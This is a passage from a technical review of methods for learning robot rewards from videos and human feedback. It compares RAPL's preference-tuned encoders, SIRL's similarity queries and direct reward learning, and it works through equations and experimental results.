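| Folding a cloth | 45% | 8% | 73% |
| Wiping a counter | 40% | 22% | 57% |

Practice with VIP's reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one run of the cloth task, the arm skipped the first corner, went straight to where it should have finished, and stopped. The goal picture showed the arm above the folded cloth, and the reward had tracked the arm instead of the cloth. In a failed attempt at the microwave task, the gripper missed the handle and pulled back anyway. VIP's reward still gave credit for this, while the motion reward gave none because the door hadn't moved. Zakka and colleagues had welcomed similar partial credit when a simulated arm approached a drawer and collided with it. Such credit can guide early learning,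 but the robot can get stuck if it can keep earning credit without finishing the task.

The comparison isn't entirely even, since VIP is a general encoder and Verghese and Atkeson trained their predictor separately for each task. In simulation, with 300,000 training steps, the two rewards did about equally well at opening a cabinet, but the motion reward did better at opening a microwave. The "human preference" in their title means the way demonstrators usually move objects, and nobody ranks videos. The motion reward would be little help to a user who wants the microwave door opened gently, because it compares the direction of motion and ignores its speed.

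The motion reward relies on a task label and an object detector to identify what matters. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, use written instructions instead. Their system, DiTaR, first learns to reconstruct a later part of a clip from an earlier part and the instruction, while a small code carries the visual information that the instruction leaves out. They then freeze that code, remove the instruction, and train a second code to supply what the instruction had provided. The reward depends on how the second code changes over time.

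On 12 simulated tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, policies trained with the benchmark's own reward alone succeeded 57% of the time, and adding DiTaR's video reward raised this to 94%. The best of the other video rewards raised it only to 65%, and two others lowered it to 40% and 13%. Part of DiTaR's lead may come from its training data, because it was trained on several large robot datasets, while the other methods were trained only on expert videos of the benchmark tasks.

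In DiTaR, the instruction determines what counts as relevant. An instruction to push two objects to the goal doesn't include keeping them together, so the distance between them could end up in the first code, where it wouldn't affect the reward.

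## The view that people should rank videos to teach the encoder

A user who never thought to mention keeping the objects together can still tell which of several videos looks better. RAPL uses these judgments only to tune the encoder, and it computes the reward from the transport cost.

Given the right features, optimal transport can already measure how far the robot's behavior is from a good example. The robot lacks those features, so Tian and colleagues use all the human feedback to learn them. An earlier method tuned image representations with a known reward for every image, but they object that this doesn't help when the reward is what has to be learned.

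### When two representations agree

Nobody can read out the embedding that a person forms of a video, so the definition of alignment relies on questions that a person and an encoder can both answer. Take three videos, i, j and k, and ask whether i is closer to j than to k. For an encoder φ, the answer is yes if

d(φ(i), φ(j)) < d(φ(i), φ(k))

where d is a distance between whole videos. The set S_φ contains every triplet for which the answer is yes. The alignment problem is to find the robot encoder φ_R that minimizes

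ℓ(S_φR, S_φH)

where φ_H is the person's representation and ℓ penalizes disagreement between the two sets. Only the order of the distances counts, so the robot's 32 numbers don't have to correspond to anything in the person's head.

Tian and colleagues took this definition from Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, where alignment is the share of triplets on which two agents agree. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also give a formula for how many triplet questions one agent must answer to describe a new object to another. If the agents' representations disagree on 10% of triplets, the formula implies nearly twice as many answers as with full agreement, and at 30% more than eight times as many. At 50% the answers carry no information, but above 50% they become useful again because the second agent can reverse them all.

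One study compared 491 image classifiers with people, using over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 participants. The classifiers that agreed most with people were far better at learning new categories from a few examples, though those that agreed least also did better than those in the middle. This somewhat supports aligning a robot's encoder with its user, but the participants judged how alike two pictures were, whereas RAPL uses people's judgments of which video is better.

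### From a ranking to a training step

For 100 videos there are 485,100 distinct triplet questions, so Tian and colleagues use a small random sample. Each time, they draw three videos and ask for a ranking from best to worst. The best video becomes the anchor, the second should lie near it, and the third should lie farther away. If i, j and k are the videos in that order, the Bradley-Terry model gives the ranking the probability

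P = exp(−d(φ(i), φ(j))) / (exp(−d(φ(i), φ(j))) + exp(−d(φ(i), φ(k))))

with the transport cost as the distance d. Training adjusts the encoder to raise this probability. In the simulations a computer ranks the videos by the ground-truth reward, so the rankings contain no mistakes.

The example with positions on a line shows what a ranking does to the weight of color, w. The anchor is the expert's video. The person prefers the capable robot, whose object has a different color and whose transport cost is 3w, to the idle robot, whose object has the expert's color and whose cost is 1. The probability of this answer is

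P = exp(−3w) / (exp(−3w) + exp(−1))

P is only 0.12 at w = 1 but 0.73 at w = 0, so training shrinks w. If each step changes w by a tenth of the slope of log P, w falls from 1 to 0.74, then 0.50, then 0.32. The reward ranks the two robots correctly once w is below 1/3, which happens at the third step.

One answer isn't enough to show that color is irrelevant. Suppose that in a second triplet, the capable robot's object has the expert's color and the idle robot's doesn't. Color now makes the rejected video more distant, so training on this triplet alone would increase w. At w = 0, the two triplets push w equally in opposite directions. At any larger w, the first has a stronger effect because the model assigns a lower probability to the person's answer to it. Training on both therefore brings w to zero. If the good attempts always happened to share the expert's color, only triplets of the second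 type would occur, and w would grow.

The rankings also don't determine which behavior is good. Suppose three videos lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A person who prefers low numbers supplies a triplet with the anchor at 0, and a person who prefers high numbers supplies one with the anchor at 2. The same encoder satisfies both, since the middle video is nearer to the anchor in each case. Which end of the line is better has to be determined by the expert videos that the reward uses for comparison.

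### What the last layer can change

The encoder is a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network pretrained to classify photographs. Tian and colleagues replace its final classification layer with one that turns the network's 512 features into 32 numbers. They train only this new layer, which has about 16,000 weights, and freeze the encoder before training the policy.

Each number in the embedding is a weighted sum of those 512 features. Training can therefore reduce the weight on a feature that responds to color, but it can't create a feature that the network never computed. The gap between two objects is hard to capture because the network averages each feature over the whole image before the last layer. RAPL's reward did teach the simulated arm to keep the objects together, so the averaged features presumably carried some information about the gap in that simple scene, though a kitchen counter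 might be harder. Because training changes so little of the network, a few rankings are less likely to distort it.

In the 2024 experiments on a real arm, a person ranked 20 sets of videos for each task. Tian and colleagues then used the resulting reward, which relied on the frozen encoder, to rank 200 more. They trained the policy on these with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred actions more likely and the rejected ones less likely, without further trial and error. Any mistake in the encoder's distances can affect all 200 rankings.

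### Two slips in the published formulas

The 2024 paper defines the distance between two videos as minus the transport cost. The probability formula already has a minus sign in front of the distance, so the two signs cancel and the video that is harder to match gets the higher probability. In the color example, the person's answer would have a probability of 0.88 at w = 1, and training would increase the weight of color to raise that probability further. The method could hardly have worked this way, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula, and removing the extra minus sign corrects it.

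Both papers also describe the training as maximum likelihood, but they maximize the sum of the rankings' probabilities. The likelihood of independent answers is the product of their probabilities, so the sum should be over the logarithms of the probabilities. *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* (Lohaus, Hennig and von Luxburg, 2019) gives the standard version for triplets, which has the same form with squared distances and minimizes the sum of the negative logarithms.

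The two sums respond very differently to bad errors. If the color weight started at 3, the person's answer would have a probability of about 0.0003. The logarithm of that probability changes by 3 per unit of w, which would push training strongly toward a smaller weight. The probability itself changes by only 0.001 per unit, so training would hardly change the weight. Such a weak response would limit the damage from a mistaken ranking, but it would also leave the encoder's worst errors in place.

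### When a better video is also a more similar one

People rank the videos by value, and RAPL infers similarity from the ranking. It assumes that if video i is better than j and j is better than k, then i is more like j than like k.

This holds if the anchor is exactly what the person wants. Research on recommendation systems often uses an ideal point model, in which a person's taste is a point in the same space as the items, and the person prefers whichever item lies closer to it. Ordering items by preference is then the same as ordering them by distance from that point. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, let the distance weigh features unequally and let features interact. Someone buying shoes may care more about price than color, for example, and may want a different material at $200 than at $50. The distance is

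‖x − u‖_M = √((x − u)ᵀ M (x − u))

where x is the item, u is the ideal point, and M is a table of weights for single features and pairs of features. Xu and Davenport estimate both u and M from answers about which of two items a person prefers.

That is good support for RAPL's central idea, because it means preferences alone can reveal how much each feature matters. The two methods are also mathematically close. If the cost between frames were the ordinary squared distance, tuning RAPL's last layer would amount to learning an M for the network's 512 features. But Xu and Davenport estimate the ideal point, while RAPL uses the best of three videos instead.

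The best video of the three is often far from ideal. Tian and colleagues draw the three at random from a collection whose scores are spread roughly evenly from worst to best, so the best one falls in the top tenth of the range only 27% of the time, and in the bottom half one time in eight.

A mediocre anchor does no harm if all the attempts lie on a single scale, such as distance from the goal. It can do harm if they go wrong in different ways. Suppose three attempts at the pushing task end like this:

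| Attempt | Farther object's distance from the goal | Gap between the objects | Ground-truth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: both objects stop short | 40 cm | 10 cm | −50 |
| B: one reaches the goal, the other doesn't | 30 cm | 30 cm | −60 |
| C: both stop even shorter | 60 cm | 10 cm | −70 |

The owner ranks the videos A, B, C. A perfect encoder would represent only these two measurements and weight them equally, as the owner does. If we compare only the final frames, A and B differ by 10 cm in distance and 20 cm in gap, a total of 30 cm, while A and C differ by only 20 cm. The encoder therefore places C closer than B to the anchor, A. If differences are measured in units of 10 cm, the owner's ranking has a probability of 0.27. Training will make this encoder worse, partly by reducing the weight it gives the gap, even though the rankings were supposed to teach it that the owner cares about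 the gap.

The problem comes from the anchor, because A, B and C are in the right order when the anchor is an expert attempt that ends at the goal with the objects 10 cm apart. They then lie 40, 50 and 60 cm away from it. Triplets with better anchors will counteract the bad ones, so the damage depends on the proportion of each. Tian and colleagues could probably avoid much of it by using their expert videos as anchors in training too.

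Even an excellent anchor can mislead the encoder if there are several good ways to do the task. Suppose the anchor shows an object passing an obstacle on the left (sideways position −1), the second-best video shows it passing on the right (1), and the worst shows it hitting the obstacle (0). Whatever weight the encoder gives to sideways position, the collision is only half as far from the anchor as the good attempt on the right. Training on this ranking pushes the weight toward zero, where the encoder can't distinguish a collision from either good route. A separate feature for closeness to the obstacle would solve the problem, but RAPL's last layer can use one only if the pretrained network already computes it. Unlike the reward, the training formula can't select the closest of several good examples.

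### Other uses for the same answers

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) presents SARA, a method that compares sets of recordings instead of using individual anchors. SARA separates the ranked pairs into a set of preferred recordings and a set of rejected ones. It randomly divides each set in half and condenses each half into one embedding. Training pulls the embeddings of the two preferred halves together, does the same for the two rejected halves, and pushes the preferred and rejected embeddings apart. The reward is the cosine similarity between an embedding of the robot's behavior so far and an embedding of the whole preferred set.

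This makes single mistakes less important. On one dataset from a simulated one-legged hopper, Rajaram and colleagues reversed 20% of the human answers, and SARA's score fell from 84.7 to 82.9. The score of a reward model trained directly on the comparisons fell from 74.5 to 49.8. Rajaram and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of about 25% among human labelers, so such errors are a real concern. But on another hopper dataset with the original answers, SARA scored 80 and a rival method scored 108.

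SARA learns from recorded positions and actions, so these results don't cover distractors in images. It also treats all preferred behavior as one kind and all rejected behavior as another, however different the failures are. Rajaram and colleagues suggest using separate groups, such as fast and slow preferred behavior, but have not tested this.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) challenges RAPL more directly by freezing the encoder, which has already learned from videos of everyday human activity. The method uses optimal transport to extend a few human answers to many unlabeled clips, matching whole clips instead of frames. If one new clip matches mostly clips that people preferred, and another matches mostly clips that they rejected, the method labels the first as better. It then trains a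 reward model directly on both the human answers and the generated labels.

With ten labeled pairs per task, policies succeeded 67.6% of the time on average across four simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 31.0% with the ten labels alone and 71.0% with the ground-truth reward. Luu and colleagues also changed the lighting, textures or background of the unlabeled clips in two tasks. Average success stayed between 73.6% and 81.6%, compared with 77.6% in the original scenes.

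So a frozen encoder can be good enough, at least for tasks such as opening a door, where a general video encoder may already separate success from failure. But none of these manipulation tasks included a personal preference like keeping two objects together, and RAPL's case for tuning the encoder is strongest for such preferences. The reward model and the policy also took their inputs from the simulator's measurements, so the altered images could affect only the generated labels.

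*Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (2019) describes a method that asks people about similarity and preference separately. People first say which of two items is more like a third, and their answers determine where the items lie in the space. They then say which items they prefer, and those answers locate their ideal point. This requires a second kind of question, but because the method doesn't infer similarity from value, it can place two equally bad failures far apart.

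## The view that people should judge similarity, not preference

RAPL's definition of alignment depends on which of two videos is closer to a third, but the people whose feedback trains its encoder say which video is best. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed asking about similarity directly, by showing a person three robot behaviors and having them pick the two most alike.

The argument for judging similarity is that people's preferences change more often than the features those preferences depend on. A user might want the robot to carry a favorite mug close to the table in case it slips, but higher when steam from a hot meal would confuse the robot's sensors. The same user might want a full mug kept away from the laptop but let a single espresso go beside it to save space. Height above the table and distance from the laptop matter throughout, so a robot that has already learned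 both features could learn each new preference from fewer comparisons.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Bobu and colleagues with introducing these similarity queries and classifies them as feedback that improves a representation without directly teaching a reward.

### A loss without a given anchor

SIRL's network turns a whole behavior into a single embedding of six numbers, so it doesn't need to match frames. The distance d between two behaviors is the squared straight-line distance between their embeddings. For an anchor A, a behavior P that should lie near it and a behavior N that should lie farther away, the triplet loss is

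L(A, P, N) = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

The loss is zero when N is farther from the anchor than P by at least the margin α. Without a margin, a network that gave every behavior the same embedding would have zero loss.

A ranking supplies an anchor, because RAPL uses the best video. Someone who picks two similar behaviors, P₁ and P₂, has not said which of them is the anchor. Bobu and colleagues therefore apply the loss from both:

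L(P₁, P₂, N) + L(P₂, P₁, N)

Suppose the embeddings lie on a line, with P₁ at 0, P₂ at 2 and N at 3, and the margin is 1. With P₁ as the anchor, the squared distances to P₂ and N are 4 and 9, so the loss is zero. But P₂ is closer to N than to P₁. With P₂ as the anchor, the loss is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4, so training pulls P₁ and P₂ together and pushes N away.

Bobu and colleagues then learn a reward for each user by freezing the representation and training another network on top of it, using that user's comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model. RAPL does not need this second round of questions, but its reward always measures closeness to a good example, whereas SIRL's can be any function of the embedding that the network can learn.

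### What each question teaches

Suppose the robot carries the mug across the table three times:

| Run | Height above the table | Horizontal distance from the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 cm | 50 cm |
| B | 20 cm | 0 cm |
| C | 30 cm | 50 cm |

Today the user wants the mug kept low and ranks the runs A, B, C. The ranking would be the same if run B had stayed clear of the laptop, so it gives no information about laptops. Suppose the distance between two runs is the difference in height plus w times the difference in distance from the laptop, with both differences in units of 10 cm. B is then 1 + 5w away from A, and C is 2 away. RAPL's training moves B closer to A relative to C, which shrinks w, just as it shrank the weight of color in the earlier example. Rankings for one task therefore can't show whether a feature is irrelevant to every task or only to that one.

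A user who sometimes worries about the laptop will probably pick A and C when asked which two runs are most alike. The embedding matches this answer only if 1 + 5w is greater than 2, so w must be above 1/5. The laptop therefore stays in the representation, where it can be used when the mug is full. But the answer doesn't show that low is better than high, so SIRL needs preference comparisons afterward.

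Similarity answers also avoid the problem with mediocre anchors. In the earlier pushing example, the owner's ranking reduced the weight of the gap between the objects. The two attempts that kept the objects close together are the most alike by the owner's measurements, so a similarity answer would increase that weight.

Information about the laptop that the representation keeps for later would distort a reward based on distance in that representation when the user doesn't care about the laptop. SIRL's second network can learn to ignore the laptop for one user and account for it for another.

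### Tests with simulated people

Bobu and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds, each with four features that matter. GridRobot is a five-by-five grid with two obstacles and a laptop. A behavior is a path between opposite corners, described by 19 numbers, and the four features are the distances to the three objects and the size of the robot's final angle. JacoRobot is a seven-jointed arm at a table with a laptop and a person nearby. Each behavior is described by 2,037 numbers, which give the positions and rotations of joints and objects over 21 time steps. The four features are the hand's height, whether it is upright, its horizontal distance from the laptop and its distance from the person.

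A simulated person answered 100 to 1,000 similarity queries by computing the four features and picking the two closest behaviors. The rival representations came from a network with random weights, an autoencoder that learned to compress and reconstruct behaviors without human answers, and networks trained to predict preferences. One preference network learned from a single ideal user who weighed all four features equally. The others learned from 10 or 50 users with different preferences, and their shared early layers became the representation.

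Bobu and colleagues measured how accurately a linear map could recover the four true features from the frozen embedding. They also tested how well the representation supported new preferences. For each of 20 new simulated users, they trained a reward on 10 to 190 comparisons and checked how many held-out comparisons it predicted correctly.

With 1,000 queries, SIRL outperformed every other method on both measures in both worlds. With only 100 queries in JacoRobot, its representation didn't help with learning rewards unless it was initialized from the autoencoder, and then it only matched the autoencoder alone. With more queries, starting from the autoencoder hurt performance, because the autoencoder worked poorly on JacoRobot's long and highly correlated input. Spreading the preference answers over more users didn't reliably help. With 1,000 answers, 50 users supply only 20 comparisons each,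 and in GridRobot the resulting representation predicted the true features worse than random weights did.

The comparison slightly favored SIRL. Every method got the same number of answers, but a similarity query has three possible answers and can carry up to 1.58 bits, while a preference query has two and can carry up to 1 bit. The simulated person also judged similarity by exactly the four features that the tests then measured, whereas real people may notice other things.

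### Why random weights often beat preferences

Bobu and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from random weights often gave better results than pretraining on preferences, which is a problem for learning representations from rankings. Their explanation is that preference training can pick up features that merely correlate with the answers, and that a wrongly biased representation is a worse starting point than random weights.

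This can happen even without a misleading correlation. The ideal user's choices depend on the sum of four features, so a network needs only the sum to predict them. Suppose one run scores 3 for staying upright and 1 for avoiding the laptop, another scores 1 and 3, and the runs are otherwise the same. Their totals are equal, so the network can give them the same embedding. If it does, the embedding can't be used to predict that a new user who cares only about avoiding the laptop would prefer the second run.

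Random weights don't systematically discard any information. Bobu and colleagues also let those weights change while they trained each new reward, so this method amounts to learning every user's reward from scratch. All the methods except SIRL did better when their representations could change, which suggests that the preference-trained representations needed correcting.

RAPL's good results are compatible with this, mainly because they concern one fixed preference at a time. Tian and colleagues tuned an encoder on a simulated user's rankings, then tested whether the robot satisfied that user's preference. For a user who cared only about progress, they trained RAPL on 150 rankings for that preference. They also transferred rewards from one robot body to another, but the user's preference stayed the same. Training for a single preference is meant to discard what the user ignores, but this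 loss counts as a failure in SIRL's tests because the next user may care about what was discarded.

The two methods also differ in their starting weights. SIRL's network for JacoRobot has about 3.1 million weights, and the preference-trained versions had to learn them all from at most 1,000 answers. RAPL starts with a pretrained image network and adjusts only the last layer. Random weights are probably a better starting point for joint positions than for pixels, since a list of positions already contains the relevant quantities in nearly usable form.

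Finally, the preference-trained networks in the SIRL experiments learned to output a score, while RAPL trains distances between videos. The finding is therefore more direct evidence against pretraining by direct reward learning than against RAPL. A fair test would compare SIRL with a RAPL encoder tuned on rankings for keeping two objects together, using both to learn a different preference about the same table. If the reasoning above is right, SIRL should do better on that test, and its advantage should shrink when the preference stays the same.

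### Ten people and a simulated arm

The evidence from real people is thinner. Bobu and colleagues recruited ten people, aged 20 to 28 and mostly with technical backgrounds, and simplified JacoRobot to two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Each participant replayed behaviors on a screen and answered 100 similarity queries, and all 1,000 answers trained one shared representation. The participants then received different scenarios, such as one where smoke in the kitchen made it best for the robot to stay high, and made 100 comparisons each. For each person, 70 comparisons trained a reward and 30 tested it, over 50 different splits.

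The only rival was the random representation. SIRL's was about twice as predictive of the true features, and the rewards built on it were more accurate:

| Comparisons used | F statistic (1 and 18 degrees of freedom) | p value | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' own | 6.02 | 0.025 | 25% |
| Own, with that person's similarity answers left out | 4.75 | 0.043 | 21% |
| Simulated | 16.11 | below 0.001 | 47% |

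The last column, calculated from the F statistics, gives the share of the variation in accuracy associated with the choice of representation. The gain was much smaller than in the simulations. Bobu and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of judging three-dimensional motion on a flat screen. Some participants changed their minds about which behaviors were similar when they changed the viewing angle.

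The results for people whose similarity answers were left out were almost the same as when their answers were included. This is the most useful finding in practice, because it means a group can share the work of teaching a representation to a robot that will later serve someone else. In a later survey, Bobu and colleagues argue that this kind of reuse should reduce the total human input, because a representation is smaller than the tasks built on it.

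But SIRL used 1,000 human answers that the random representation did not. So the study shows that similarity answers help, but not whether 1,000 rankings would have helped more.

### What counts as alike

Some participants found it hard to trade off the two features. If runs A and B are equally high and runs B and C are equally far from the laptop, choosing the most similar pair requires deciding how many centimeters of height are worth a centimeter of distance, which looks very much like a preference. Bobu and colleagues accept that similarity answers may not be entirely free of preferences, and that similarity queries, like preference comparisons, get harder when several features change at once.

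Bobu and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the study itself. The participants had no robot at home and weren't used to living with one, so the researchers told them which features might matter and almost "engineered" their representations. People who own robots and know them well might answer more naturally, though nobody has yet shown this. Bobu and colleagues also suggest choosing queries in rounds, so that later queries isolate single features as the representation improves, and giving less weight to answers that people took a long time to give.

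SIRL is partly protected against a poor trade-off because the reward network can adjust the weights afterward. In the mug example, any w above 1/5 fits the similarity answer. The serious failure is a weight near zero, which would make the feature hard to recover.

People's sense of similarity also shifts with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. When the context is a picture of a deer, people's choices group the dog with the cart, while a model that ignores context groups the canoe with the cart. Letting the context change the weights of the features improved predictions of the odd one out by up to 15%. Some of this effect was built into the data, because people had chosen the two pictures most like a central one, and Born and colleagues converted those choices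 into triplets. Even so, a user who has just smelled smoke may group robot behaviors by height and group them differently the next day, and SIRL's single set of distances would have to average over both groupings.

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, object that similarity queries keep people from customizing the robot, which is what they came to do, and that an unmotivated person may answer carelessly. In their study, 25 people designed signals for a small household robot by browsing thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. The behaviors a person tried out counted as explored, and the other options offered counted as ignored. Each triplet took two behaviors from one group and one from the other, and the training used SIRL's two-way loss. With 42 new people, the resulting features captured preferences better than self-supervised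 ones, with fewer questions and fewer dimensions.

This saves effort, but the triplets then reflect interest more than similarity, because two sounds that someone skipped may have nothing in common except that they didn't attract attention. The triplets resemble SARA's division of recordings into preferred and rejected sets.

### Similarity questions about images

SIRL's networks received positions and angles rather than images, and Tian and colleagues cite this restriction to low-dimensional inputs as a reason for their own approach. The restriction leaves a large gap in the evidence, because camera images contain colors and backgrounds that people notice easily, and people answering a similarity query aren't told to ignore them. If a user pairs two videos because both show a red block, training will preserve color. Training on rankings at least doesn't reward encoding color when it varies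 independently of how good the behavior is.

The closest test with images involved robot swarms. Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, drew the paths of 24 simulated robots as small grayscale pictures and had a person sort some of them into classes. Any two pictures from one class and a third from another form a triplet, so sorting 30 pictures into three classes of ten yields 2,700 triplets, while showing them three at a time would yield ten answers. But sorting can't show which of two pictures in the same class is more similar to a third.

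On held-out triplets for the simpler robots, accuracy was 69.1% with random weights, 86.5% with self-supervised training, and 88.1% with the full method, which used human labels. For robots with a second sensor, self-supervised training reached 72.1% and the full method 74.3%. The human labels therefore added about two percentage points at most, and some of that gain may be due to a filter that removed uninteresting behaviors from the training data. The pictures had no colors or backgrounds to ignore, and the aim was to discover new swarm behaviors, so there was no reward to test.

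Two other projects use similarity judgments to find varied solutions. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) uses judgments of which of two items is more like a third. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) collects judgments of which two of three items are most alike and which two are most different, which ranks all three pairs by similarity. Neither uses these judgments to learn what a robot should be rewarded for.

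*Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* uses triplets to learn robot rewards from images, but ranks the videos in each triplet by quality rather than by similarity. It suggests that judging three videos is probably more burdensome than judging two, and leaves the human side of the question to future work. As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have collected both similarity judgments and preference rankings of robot videos from the same people and trained a reward on each.

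## The view that comparisons should train the reward directly

Direct reward learning needs only comparisons, whereas SIRL requires people to answer two kinds of question and RAPL needs good example videos as well as rankings. Direct reward learning has no expert video to match and no fixed distance measure, so its single network has to learn both which features matter and how much to reward them from the same comparisons.

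Early versions relied on hand-made features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had the reward network learn the features instead. People watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the better one, which took them three to five seconds on average. Meanwhile, the policy trained on the current reward and produced new clips, and the reward network kept learning from all the comparisons so far. The network was trained to predict people's choices using the Bradley-Terry model, modified to assume a 10% chance that a person answers at random. The predicted probability of either answer therefore never falls below 5%, which keeps one mistaken answer from dominating training.

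On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons produced policies nearly as good as those trained with the true reward. The researchers then used comparisons to teach two behaviors for which no reward existed. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, they taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, which people can easily recognize but could hardly demonstrate with such a body. With 1,300 comparisons, they taught a car in a racing game to stay level with the others, although changes in the background disrupted its driving.

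### What a score can express and a distance can't

Christiano and colleagues contrast their method with that of Wilson and colleagues (2012), who assumed that the reward is the distance to an unknown ideal policy. RAPL makes a similar assumption, which means it cannot represent some ordinary preferences.

Suppose the example video shows a robot wiping eight of ten crumbs off a table. If each crumb counts as 1, a reward based on distance from the example gives 0 to a robot that also removes eight and −2 to a robot that removes all ten. Comparisons can teach a network that fewer crumbs are always better, so that the robot that removes all ten scores higher. A video of a spotless table would also solve the problem, but someone has to be able to make one, and for a goal such as speed, a better attempt may always be possible.

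Distances can also limit how much one bad moment counts. The cosine distance between two embeddings is at most 2, so in a 50-frame video that otherwise matches the example, one frame in which the robot swings a knife past someone's hand adds at most 2/50, or 0.04, to the transport cost. A careful robot that differs from the example by 0.05 in every frame has a cost of 0.05, so it ranks below the robot that swings the knife. A learned score has no such limit, so it can subtract as much for the knife as needed to match people's answers.

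This freedom makes the reward harder to learn. Without an example to constrain it, the score can keep rising in situations that nobody has compared, as it did for the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' reaching task. Tian and colleagues report that their directly trained reward responded to irrelevant parts of the image.

People may also have to keep comparing behaviors while the policy trains. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies went on endlessly. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) made early training easier by having the policy imitate an expert first, then training the reward on both demonstrations and comparisons.

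### Learning from other people's robots

A reward model learns more from one user's answers if it has already trained on a large collection of robot videos. Recent systems start from a vision-language model, a network that is trained on images and text and can answer questions about a picture or video.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained such a model on scores instead of comparisons. It receives a video and an instruction and rates the result from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). Most robot recordings show successes, so they created artificial failures by cutting successful videos short or by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is only a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf. Without these artificial failures, the average error of the smaller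 of their two models rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

The larger model, trained on 45,072 examples, had an average error of 0.67 points on tasks it hadn't seen, the lowest of 22 models. On a real robot arm, practice with its ratings raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person marked each attempt instead, success reached 75% with the monkey and 90% with the drawer.

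Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) return to comparisons in *ROBOMETER* because failures are hard to score. In a successful demonstration, progress can rise from 0 to 1. A failed attempt may advance, slip back and advance again, so it's unclear what score each frame should get, even though the success was clearly better.

Their collection holds about 1.06 million recordings from 21 types of robot and from people. About 140,000 of these come from datasets that include failures or attempts of mixed quality. Software builds the comparisons in three ways:

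- It pairs two attempts at the same instruction that had different outcomes.
- It pairs videos of two different tasks and prefers the one that matches the instruction.
- It pairs a successful video with a copy that runs partly or wholly backward, as if the robot were undoing its work.

Some of the source datasets contain scores from human evaluators, but no user ranks videos for Robometer.

The network receives eight frames from each video, so it can't use a video's length to judge its quality. It predicts which video is better, how far the task has progressed at each frame of the first video, and whether the task is complete. The training loss is the sum of the losses for these three predictions. For a successful demonstration, the progress target for frame t of T is t/T, so the fourth of eight frames should get 0.5 even if the robot was pausing. VIP also used time as a measure of progress,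 which caused problems.

In Robometer, the robot's reward comes from the progress output, while the comparisons train a separate output, so the comparisons can improve the reward only by changing the layers that the two outputs share. Robometer therefore uses comparisons partly as RAPL does, to shape a representation, but Robometer's comparisons concern task success rather than one person's taste.

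Liang and colleagues measured the effect on recordings from three institutions that none of the compared models had trained on. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs the reward orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. Without ties, a τ of 0.64 means the reward orders 82% of pairs correctly.

| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ordering of good and bad attempts (τ) | Average reward gap between success and failure |
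|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With failed attempts added too | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The correlation with time barely changes from row to row. A reward can rise smoothly through every successful video and still score failures almost as high as successes. Comparisons largely corrected this, even before the training data included real failures. The pretrained model was also essential, because τ fell to 0.01 when Liang and colleagues replaced it with a smaller network.

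The better of the two RoboReward models scored 0.50 on the same test. Robometer's method scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so most of Robometer's lead came with the larger dataset. RoboReward's five-point scale also produces ties, which add nothing to τ.

The gains carried over to robot learning. On a real arm, the general-purpose policy π0 began with 20% success at a one-stage task. After at most 45 minutes of practice, it reached 85% with Robometer's reward and 55% with RoboReward's, which often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so 85% and 55% mean 17 and 11 successes. Robometer also detected when the task was complete, so people only had to reset the scene.

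Liang and colleagues tested three other uses of Robometer. A robot of a type missing from the training data learned from a fixed mixture of good and poor demonstrations, and its success rate with Robometer's reward was 2.4 times that with the best alternative. A policy that imitated clips Robometer selected from an unlabeled collection succeeded 4.5 times as often as one that imitated the best rival selection. Robometer also detected failures somewhat better than RoboReward, with an average F1 score (which balances missed failures against false alarms) of 0.81, compared with 0.74.

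Light tuning that needs only one graphics processor raised Robometer's τ from 0.44 to 0.79 on a separate dataset of failures and corrections. The original vision-language model reached 0.07 with the same tuning. But that dataset has about 11,000 recordings, while the people in RAPL's hardware experiments ranked 20 sets of videos per task.

None of this training teaches Robometer that a user wants a bag of chips lifted by its edges. A demonstration in which the gripper squeezes the middle still counts as a complete success, and nothing in the automatic comparisons would rank it below a gentler one. Liang and colleagues also note that the model can't detect contact forces or an unstable grip until they have a visible effect, and by then the chips may be broken.

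### Sharing an encoder among people who disagree

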